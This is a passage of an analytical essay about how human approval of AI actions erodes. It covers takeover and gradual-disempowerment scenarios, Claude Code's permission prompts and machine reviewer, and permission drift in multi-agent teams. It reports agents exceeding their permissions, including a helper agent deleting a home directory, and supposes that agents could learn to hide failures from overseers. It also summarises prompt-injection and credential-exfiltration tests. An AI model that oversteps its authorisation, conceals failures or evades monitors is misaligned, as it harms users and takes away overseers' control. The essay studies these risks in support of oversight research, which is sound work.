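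Christiano also considered AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while people can replace them. If many of them failed together, during a war for example, people could recover only if they had already made a large and expensive effort to depend less on machines. In another of his endings, there is no visible disaster, but military leaders give an order and find that it is ignored and their authority is only nominal. This is worse than nominal approval, because an approver who starts paying attention can still refuse.

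Competition between companies plays a larger part in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher. Critch imagined software that first advises managers and then replaces them. Companies that use it close deals faster, trade more and more with each other, and form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Waiting for banks run by people becomes "a waste of time", so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. The companies supply people with cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. Eventually their factories use up or destroy the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

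Critch told several versions of this story, all with the same ending. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, the banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries then do the same or fall behind. Critch calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one whose outcome depends little on who carries out which step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member. Similarly, reforming a single company might achieve little while the competition continues. But an author can give every version the same ending, so the stories explain a mechanism without showing how likely it is.

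Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, explained the drift by natural selection. It requires only that individuals differ, that later versions resemble earlier ones and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems are likely to meet all three conditions, since companies copy and adapt whatever works best. Suppose half of all systems wait for a person's approval and half do not, and those that do not wait spread 10% faster each year. They will make up about 72% of the total after ten years and 92% after 25, even if no company ever decides to abolish approval. (The figures are invented, and a rule that removed the 10% advantage would stop the shift.)

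Hendrycks also expected companies to drop checks deliberately. People would examine the systems' work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency". But even if a thousand checked decisions contain no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million unchecked decisions would include about 3,000 mistakes.

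He also argued that competition would favour AI systems that deceive people, seek power or break rules when they can get away with it. This claim is more speculative, because developers can test for such behaviour and select against it. Hendrycks doubted, however, that they could eliminate all deception this way.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without a sudden advance in AI or AI systems scheming against them. In the paper's view, economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people's work. Companies make what workers want to buy, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a dictator needs security forces, whose members can refuse an order. If AI did this work, the economy could gradually stop meeting human needs, even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Governments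 funded by oil revenue already have less reason to listen to their citizens, and taxes on AI profits could have the same effect.

They expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind, possibly so far that they can no longer compete. They think laws requiring oversight would mostly be "stopgaps", because the more a rule costs a company, the more it gains by evading the rule. They also quote a 2024 essay in which Critch gave a personal estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result.

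### The argument in four premises

The four accounts differ about what AI systems would do with their power, and Christiano wrote little about speed. Between them, however, they support a common argument about approval:

1. Approval takes time, so an organisation that waits for it acts more slowly.
2. Faster organisations take business or power from slower ones.
3. Organisations that have already automated prefer partners who answer at once, which penalises those who still wait.
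4. People lose skills they no longer use and come to depend on the automated systems, so restoring approval becomes very costly.

If all four premises hold widely enough, human approval permanently disappears from most important decisions. This would be a catastrophe only if the automated systems also did serious harm that people would have prevented. Software that did what a company's shareholders wanted would presumably not destroy the air they breathe. The argument therefore works only if the software does not do what its owners want, or if competition is so strong that owners who see the danger would lose to rivals if they stopped alone. Critch's stories include both conditions.

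Keeping a person in the loop would not always help, either. In one of Critch's shorter stories, a flash war starts after people approve retaliation based on a false alarm. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power.

All four premises are at least partly empirical, and the evidence is strongest for the claim that approval takes time. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, filled orders much faster once it automated, although much of the work in an economy can wait a day.

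The evidence that faster organisations win is mixed. Speed helps most when being first is valuable and somebody else bears the consequences of mistakes. The same exchange had lost most of its share of trading by 2009, but it competed under Regulation NMS, a rule that penalised waiting. Knight Capital was fast, but within months of its 2012 trading error it agreed to a takeover by a rival.

The preference for automated partners matters most to the argument, because it would let automation spread to organisations that would rather keep their approvals. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2023 paper in which Critch and Stuart Russell predict this preference. In a small model of how it could work, ten companies trade with one another, and a company that waits for human approval loses $1,000 a month for each partner that has automated. One company automates for its own reasons. The other nine value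 their approvals at $500, $1,500, $2,500 and so on up to $8,500 a month. The company that values approval at $500 now loses $1,000 by waiting, so it automates. The next company then loses $2,000 to keep approvals it values at $1,500, so it automates too. This continues until all ten have automated.

But if the company that valued approval at $1,500 had valued it at $2,500, perhaps because of a small fine for going without it, the process would have stopped after two companies. The outcome can thus depend on a minor early difference, which gives regulators more hope than Critch's stories suggest. There is also little direct evidence that automated companies avoid slower partners, and some customers prefer slower ones. After the CrowdStrike crash, the company let customers decide when to install its updates, which slowed delivery but protected them from its mistakes.

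Bainbridge described how individual operators lose skill. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies may stop training people for a task as soon as they expect AI to take it over, before AI can do it. Researchers could check this with data on hiring and training. Organisations have also pulled back from automation, as Amazon did after the DynamoDB and Kiro outages. In both cases the failure was obvious and the staff still had the necessary skills. Nobody can test whether a whole economy could do the same after decades of automation, and if the pessimists are right, the answer would come too late to act on.

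### Liability, slow adoption and institutions

One reply is that the law can make skipping approval unprofitable. Suppose approval costs a company $20 per decision in lost time and prevents a $1 million accident once in 10,000 decisions, or an average of $100 in damage per decision. If the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, approval saves it $10 per decision, which is less than the $20 cost, so it drops approval. If the law made it pay for all of the damage, it would keep approval.

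Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 billion caused $100 billion of damage, it could pay for at most 1%. Rules that apply before any harm occurs avoid this problem. Under the market access rule, for example, no American broker can legally gain an advantage by trading without limits on its orders.

Critch and Kulveit's team would answer that countries compete as well. Competing countries can still agree on common rules, as they have in aviation, where airlines worldwide follow ICAO's standards. But every country has an immediate reason to cooperate on aviation, because two aircraft that follow different rules may collide. A country that relaxed its rules on automated companies might prosper for years before anyone noticed the harm.

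Another reply is that organisations change slowly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would take decades to transform the economy, however fast the technology improved. Ajeya Cotra restated two of their reasons at the start of *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, her conversation with Narayanan. Developers of products such as self-driving cars have to wait for failures under real conditions to learn from them, and people may be reluctant to be test subjects in the meantime.

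Slow adoption gives people time to notice mistakes and write rules, but it does not remove the pressure. It answers the concern only if institutions use that time well. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slow process that is compatible with decades of adoption. The obstacles to adoption are also weaker where AI works on software or AI research, since it can test many of its results on a computer within minutes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan took the prospect of automated AI research seriously. They still expected human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, and they called for institutional reform.

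People can control a system without approving each of its actions. Narayanan and Kapoor list audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs as alternatives to a person in the loop. Collision avoidance on airliners works this way. Pilots no longer make the split-second decision, but regulators, investigators and standards bodies still make the slower decisions that determine how the system behaves.

This is the best reply to the claim that losing approvals means losing control, but it depends on institutions being able to act. Kulveit and colleagues expect regulators to need AI to understand what other AI systems are doing, and companies to spend their growing wealth on political influence. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether auditors, courts and legislatures can stay independent of the systems they oversee, which is a more useful question than how many individual approvals survive.

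### Anthropic's self-imposed delays

AI laboratories are a current test, because their leaders say they feel this pressure and want to resist it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

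In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had opposed slowing down two days earlier.

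Anthropic then acted alone. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced two delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay, and customers could still use the existing models.

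The other delay is a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. The wait doesn't require anyone's consent, but it delays work as an approval requirement would. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

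Forecasters quickly estimated what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives results from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

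| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
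| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The delays are short because researchers continue their work with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while the new one sits idle. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models might be enough for AI to reach a critical level. If all capabilities research stopped for 14 days at each generation, the total delay would be 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate. Since both sets of estimates come from the same model, their rough agreement does not confirm them. Lifland stresses that his estimates are very uncertain and thinks the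 figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

Amodei judged the six weeks by a different standard. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, because a company that pauses can lose much of its lead while its rivals carry on and the industry as a whole develops dangerous AI at nearly the same time. Critch's argument about reforming a single company would predict this.

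Critics want a much greater slowdown than Amodei proposes. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

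Anthropic has shown that a company can accept some delay without being forced to by a law or an accident. Investors did not obviously punish it. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. But one morning's share price is poor evidence, and investors may have thought the delays would cost the company little money.

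Anthropic chose a waiting period of 14 days for itself, while Amodei wants 60 to 90 days for everyone. The difference fits the view that companies will wait longer if their rivals must wait too, but it could also reflect caution about an untried measure. A harder test will come if a competitor releases a stronger model while Anthropic's newest one is still in its waiting period.

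## Coding assistants that ask permission, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has also had to decide how often its coding agent, Claude Code, should wait for a person's approval. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. A wrong command can delete a database or publish a password, so the agent originally asked before changing almost anything. By the end of 2026, a machine reviewer had replaced the person as the default approver.

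### How a permission prompt works

In a permission prompt, an AI agent asks its user to allow one action. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes early rules that let Claude Code read files and run a few harmless commands freely but required explicit approval for most other operations.

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* shows a typical prompt for permission to run a project's tests. The prompt displays the exact command with a short description. The user can approve the command, approve it and skip the prompt for similar commands, approve it and switch to a machine reviewer, or refuse. The agent waits for the answer, which puts the user in the loop.

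Each step of a programming task usually depends on the result of the last one, so a single unanswered prompt can stop the whole job. A task that produces 40 prompts takes just over three minutes longer if the user answers each in five seconds, but more than three hours longer if the user is doing something else and each prompt waits five minutes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users could not start a large task and walk away.

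### Ways around the prompts

Users can avoid this wait in several ways:

| What the user does | What happens to the approval |
|---|---|
| Chooses "don't ask again" or writes an allow-rule | It becomes an advance authorization for a class of actions |
| Turns on the mode that bypasses permissions | It disappears for nearly all actions |
| Turns on auto mode | A machine reviewer takes over |
| Clicks "yes" without reading | It becomes nominal |

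A "don't ask again" approval can last much longer than the task that prompted it. For file edits it expires when the session ends, but for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) it applies permanently within that project. Allow-rules can also permit more than they seem to. One that lets the agent run any Python program lets it do almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet.

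Such broad rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that had much the same effect. About 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

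Experienced users gave the agent more freedom. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an Anthropic study from early 2026, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had stopped approving each step and instead intervened when something went wrong, which is a move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight. Part of the difference may be due to selection, since people who dislike delegating to an agent may never reach 750 sessions.

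This kind of supervision depends on the user noticing trouble in time. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that trouble becomes harder to notice as agents write more complicated commands. The same study found that 87% of actions in simple tasks on Anthropic's API had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% in complex tasks.

Another way to reduce prompts is to restrict what the agent can reach. Anthropic added a sandbox, an enclosed environment where Claude Code can change files in its workspace but by default cannot use the network. This cut permission prompts by 84%. The user no longer decides on most individual actions, but the sandbox still limits the damage if the user isn't paying attention.

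### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic said that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. In March 2026 the company reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. It took this as a sign that many people were clicking by reflex.

The approval rate alone cannot show this, as with the change boards that approved nearly everything. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous request and no others will approve 99.9% of all requests.

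Anthropic also compared single actions with plans, in which the agent describes what it will do before starting. Users rejected 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of plans. A plan is easier to understand than a line of code, and it arrives when the user is thinking about the task as a whole. But a plan also contains more to object to. If users had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step, they would reject about 39% of 16-step plans. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference doesn't measure how well they catch dangers.

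People can also defer to an agent on larger decisions without realising how much. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a randomised trial in which 50 analysts used an AI coding agent to evaluate a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. More than half later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. Because both options were defensible, the trial measured how much the agent influenced the analysts, not whether it led them into error. The results suggest that asking people to approve whole plans instead of single commands would not ensure that they judge independently.

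### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative to bypassing permissions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reading and edits inside the project go ahead without review, partly because programmers can inspect those edits later. A separate model reviews most other actions, including most shell commands, by comparing them with the user's instructions and a list of prohibited behaviour.

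The review has two stages. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If the filter blocks an action, the model reasons through the case before making a final decision. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to win approval.

When the machine reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one extra attempt, whereas an unanswered permission prompt can delay the work for hours.

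Anthropic tested the first version of the machine reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Anthropic also collected 52 real cases in which an agent had done, or tried to do, something dangerous that went beyond its instructions. The reviewer missed 17% of these. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

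In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the machine reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Users who approve actions themselves have an advantage because they know what they meant. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

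In August, Anthropic nevertheless made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. By December, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it was the built-in default for all interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Users and their employers can still choose manual approval.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Before changing the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they handled permission prompts. During each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, and no dangerous command ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the machine reviewer.

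The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and the machine reviewer blocked 89%. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Machine reviewer blocked | Machine reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the machine reviewer and a human tester would have stopped 943 commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% with the machine reviewer alone to 89.6%. If the two had made mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the machine reviewer allowed. They caught only six, which suggests that the commands it missed were also harder for people to recognise.

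The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the machine reviewer's rate stayed the same. Some of this decline could reflect differences between people, since those who click quickly are likely to see more prompts.

However, fatigue during the session cannot explain most of the failures. Even near the start, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If they had stayed as alert as they were at first, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, so shorter sessions or regular breaks would have made little difference. The testers may already have had a habit of clicking "yes", or may not have thought reading prompts was part of the job.

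### Whether machine review is safer

Anthropic concluded that auto mode was safer than a typical user's review. The company had a commercial interest in this result, because customers can give an agent more work if they don't have to watch it. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes.

The testers also had less reason to be careful than ordinary users, because they weren't working on their own projects and would lose nothing if a command deleted everything in the test environment. But knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful. Real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as these testers did to match the machine reviewer, so Anthropic's conclusion is probably right for clearly dangerous commands shown in a stream of routine prompts.

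The study is weaker evidence about subtler mistakes. The 52 real cases in the March test included some that Anthropic's employees had refused, so attentive people working on their own projects could recognise at least some of them. The study also tested only one way of using human judgment, and did not test a person who sees a few important requests a day or one who reviews only what a machine has flagged.

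Using the same machine reviewer everywhere creates a risk that average detection rates don't show. Suppose agents propose a new kind of harmful command to 10,000 users. If the machine reviewer always approves that kind of command, it will stop none of the 10,000. People who each have a 13.6% chance of noticing the harm would stop about 1,360, and their complaints may alert the developer. CrowdStrike's faulty update showed how one mistaken check can let the same error through on millions of machines. However, the developer can correct a central reviewer for everyone at once.

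Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

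These percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have had the higher rate of serious harm across all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic's documentation recommends. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. The comparison is consistent with the tester study but cannot show that auto mode caused the lower rate.

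### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, also tested auto mode with artificial attacks. It shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which used them to improve the machine reviewer. The share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7% across the shared attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so these figures do not estimate how often auto mode fails in normal use.

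Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. The attempts succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the machine reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly afterwards.

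Even with permissions bypassed, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the machine reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The test is therefore better evidence of the models' own resistance to attacks than of auto mode's effect. The results for OpenAI's model are clearer evidence that a reviewer can help, because the success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with machine review.

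An attacker can also deceive the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious request. Claude sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that a reviewer looking for departures from the user's wishes would see nothing unusual, since the request came from the user. Only limits on which files and addresses the agent could reach would have reliably prevented the leak. Auto mode's reviewer is now never supposed to approve certain actions, including sending secrets outside.

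The programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he pointed out that it had still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wanted more independent evidence on prompt injection and doubted that any version could stop some attacks involving malicious third-party software, so he preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

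### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that it will be hard to help people catch more dangerous commands because "oversight degrades the overseer". They think prolonged use of AI agents weakens the attention, judgment and skill that people need to supervise those agents.

They argue that someone who gives an agent a task wants to finish it but also has to judge whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and text faster than anyone can examine them, so users rely on shortcuts. Some programmers, for example, treat the agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Since most steps need no correction, users gradually lose awareness and skill, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators, and beginners may never become skilled.

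Mitchell and colleagues suggest that training could make this worse. Developers use people's reactions to improve their systems, and if they count a quick approval as a success, training may favour whatever gets approved quickly, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users would then look even less carefully, and their approvals would become still less informative. Suppose users approve 85% of plans that list the risks and 95% of equally good plans that leave them out. A developer who selects for approval will choose the plans without the warnings, even if nobody intended to make users careless. An agent that could predict what a user won't inspect might also learn to hide its failures there.

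The paper is a position paper with no new experiment. It draws on earlier research on automation, studies of people using generative AI, and programmers' accounts of supervising agents. This evidence gives good reason to expect inattention and excessive trust. It gives weaker support for the claim that overseeing agents causes a lasting loss of ability, because much of it concerns other kinds of automation or short-term effects. The authors call the training loop potential. They cite evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, which makes part of the loop plausible, but they do not show that the loop has occurred with agents' permission prompts.

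Anthropic's tester study supports the claim about attention, but it followed people through single sessions and did not measure their skills before and after. A randomised trial of 52 developers, described in Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), is more relevant to skill. Developers with AI assistance scored lower on comprehension, except when they used it for explanations instead of delegating the work. This suggests people learn less from work they hand over, although supervising agents for months might have different effects.

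Evidence from everyday programming is less pessimistic. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after their projects began using agents. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But so did those of 228 developers on projects without agent activity, so it would be wrong to attribute the change to agents based on the before-and-after comparison alone. Developers working with agents tested their code somewhat more and wrote much longer descriptions of their changes. Some developers in the comparison group may have used AI tools that left no trace in the project, which would make any effect of agents harder to detect.

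*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found closer scrutiny of code in data from 718 companies. After companies adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. People who click through permission prompts may still examine the finished code, or have a colleague who does. That review can catch a bug before release, but it comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a database while it works. Review had also become a bottleneck that limited the companies' gains from agents, which gives them a reason to weaken it. Neither study planted faults to test whether reviewers noticed them, so neither can show whether reviewers' ability to catch mistakes had changed.

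Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns information for a person to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise while it works. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This is a good reason not to rely on adaptation, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

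Another objection is that better explanations and records would solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that a tired user may not read an explanation, and a persuasive one can increase trust in a wrong decision. Better displays also cannot fix a job that requires someone to approve requests all day. (Their own proposals cover working conditions as well as software.)

The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once developers can make AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that a system trained on people's preferences would inherit those people's weaknesses. They would accept such training if developers compared approvals with an independent measure of how well people were checking. Without that measure, a system trained on the approvals in Anthropic's tester study would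 have counted 910 dangerous commands as successes.

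## Teams of AI agents, 2025 to 2026

A programmer may run several coding agents at once to get work done faster than one could. A lead agent assigns work to the others and combines their results. But a team sends its user more requests for approval than a single agent would, and some decisions the user would have made pass to other agents or to nobody.

### How a team shares its work

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature that lets Claude Code agents work as a team. The user describes a job to the lead agent, which starts other agents, called teammates, and writes a shared list of tasks. No agent can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. A teammate that finishes one task takes the next available one. Teammates can also message each other.

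Suppose a lead agent divides the work on a new payment page into a database change, server code that depends on it, and a final test. If the agent changing the database asks for permission to alter a table while the user is at lunch, the server code and the test have to wait. Anthropic says that teams work best when teammates can operate independently, such as when three agents check the same code for different kinds of fault. For a sequence of dependent steps, it recommends a single session or simpler helper agents.

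Even independent teammates depend on the same user for approval, because all their permission prompts appear in the lead agent's session. Anthropic suggests starting with three to five teammates, about the number at which waits grew sharply in the earlier queue calculation. The pressure to keep a team moving leads directly to advance authorization. Anthropic acknowledges that the prompts can create friction and advises users to approve common operations in advance to reduce interruptions.

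### Plans approved on arrival

For risky work, a teammate can start in a read-only mode that stays on until it has written a plan and received approval. In early 2026 the lead agent judged these plans itself, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Code Agent Teams*, a guide from a company that sells add-ons for Claude Code. The lead could reject a plan with comments, and the teammate then revised and resubmitted it. Users did not approve each plan but could give the lead rules, such as accepting only plans that included tests.

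By October the procedure had changed. Claude Code now approves each plan as soon as it arrives, "without the lead reviewing it", and the teammate begins work. Decisions in a team are now divided as follows:

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Starting a teammate | The lead agent, without asking the user to confirm |
| Approving a teammate's plan | Claude Code, automatically |
| Allowing an edit or command | The user, an advance rule or a machine reviewer, depending on the settings |
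| Marking a task as complete | The teammate, unless an automatic check set up by the user blocks it |

Anthropic describes the new procedure openly but does not give a reason for it. The approval is nominal, since nobody examines the plan. The teammate still has to study the code before changing it, which is useful. But users lost a chance to apply their own rules to a whole plan. This matters because Claude Code's users had rejected plans far more often than single actions.

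A teammate's edits and commands still go through permission checks after the automatic approval. An agent cannot answer a permission prompt or consent on the user's behalf, and a teammate that has been refused an action may not pass it to another teammate to get around the refusal. In auto mode, the machine reviewer also checks messages between agents and does not accept an agent's claim that the user has approved something.

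The user of an agent team can lose control of decisions in four ways: agents inherit permissions, one agent approves another's actions, summaries hide choices, and later agents build on early commitments.

### Inherited permissions

Claude Code's teammates start with the lead agent's permission mode, except for one mode that allows only pre-approved tools. If the user has turned off permission checks for the lead, they are off for every teammate. The user can change a teammate's mode later but cannot set modes individually at the start. Someone willing to watch one unrestricted agent may therefore end up with several.

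Teammates automatically receive the lead's permission to act, but they may not learn of limits the user placed on it. They get the project's written instructions and a briefing from the lead, but not the lead's conversation with the user. If the user said in that conversation that nothing should go online before Friday, a teammate will know only if the lead passes this on.

In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such limits fail. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user required approval for certain actions. For example, an agent might have to prepare a batch of payments without issuing them, although it had the tools to do both. Nobody attacked the agents or urged them to break the rules.

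A single agent carried out reserved actions in at most 1% of tasks. Teams of equals, with no overall supervisor, did so in 0.7%, and teams with supervisors who divided the work and passed it down did so in 11.7%. That last rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three. The supervised teams also completed the required work in more tasks, 97.1% against 86.1% for teams of equals, so a company that measured only output would choose the riskier arrangement. Teams with more levels also had more agents and more handoffs, so the number of levels may not explain the whole increase. Claude Code's teammates cannot start teams of their own, which limits the number of levels, though they can use helper agents.

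Xu and colleagues also cite a real case from July 2026. A user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project folder, and a helper agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI found that the agent had been running with full access to the computer's files, which the request had not authorised.

One remedy is to give each new agent fewer permissions than the agent that created it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues, without an experiment, that an agent should pass on only the access that a delegated task requires. When Xu's team tested a policy that let permissions only narrow as they passed from agent to agent, it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that agents needed to make and reduced task completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. Checking every action against the user's original request worked better. It reduced unauthorised actions with every set of models the team tried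 and lowered overall completion by only 1.6 points.

### Approval by another agent

An agent that approves another's work may trust it too readily. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the "confused deputy" problem in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's AI Safety Institute. An agent that lacks permission for an action asks one that has permission to take it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. They think language models are especially prone to this because developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind an instruction. Claude Code's rules about messages between agents address this danger.

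Two agents may also make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Suppose a lead agent checks a teammate's answers by working them out itself, and gets half of the teammate's mistakes wrong too. If 60% of those answers match, the lead will confirm 30% of the teammate's mistakes. (The half is invented.)

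This evidence covers answers to questions, not how often a lead agent approves a bad plan, so the objection to the lead's former role in Claude Code rests mostly on argument. Part of that argument concerns incentives. The lead is instructed to finish the job, much as the sales manager in Victor and Blackburn's example wants the order to go through. A separate machine reviewer has no such task, and in Anthropic's tester study one blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Handing approval to a machine may be safer than leaving it with a tired person, but that depends on which machine it is and what task it has been given.

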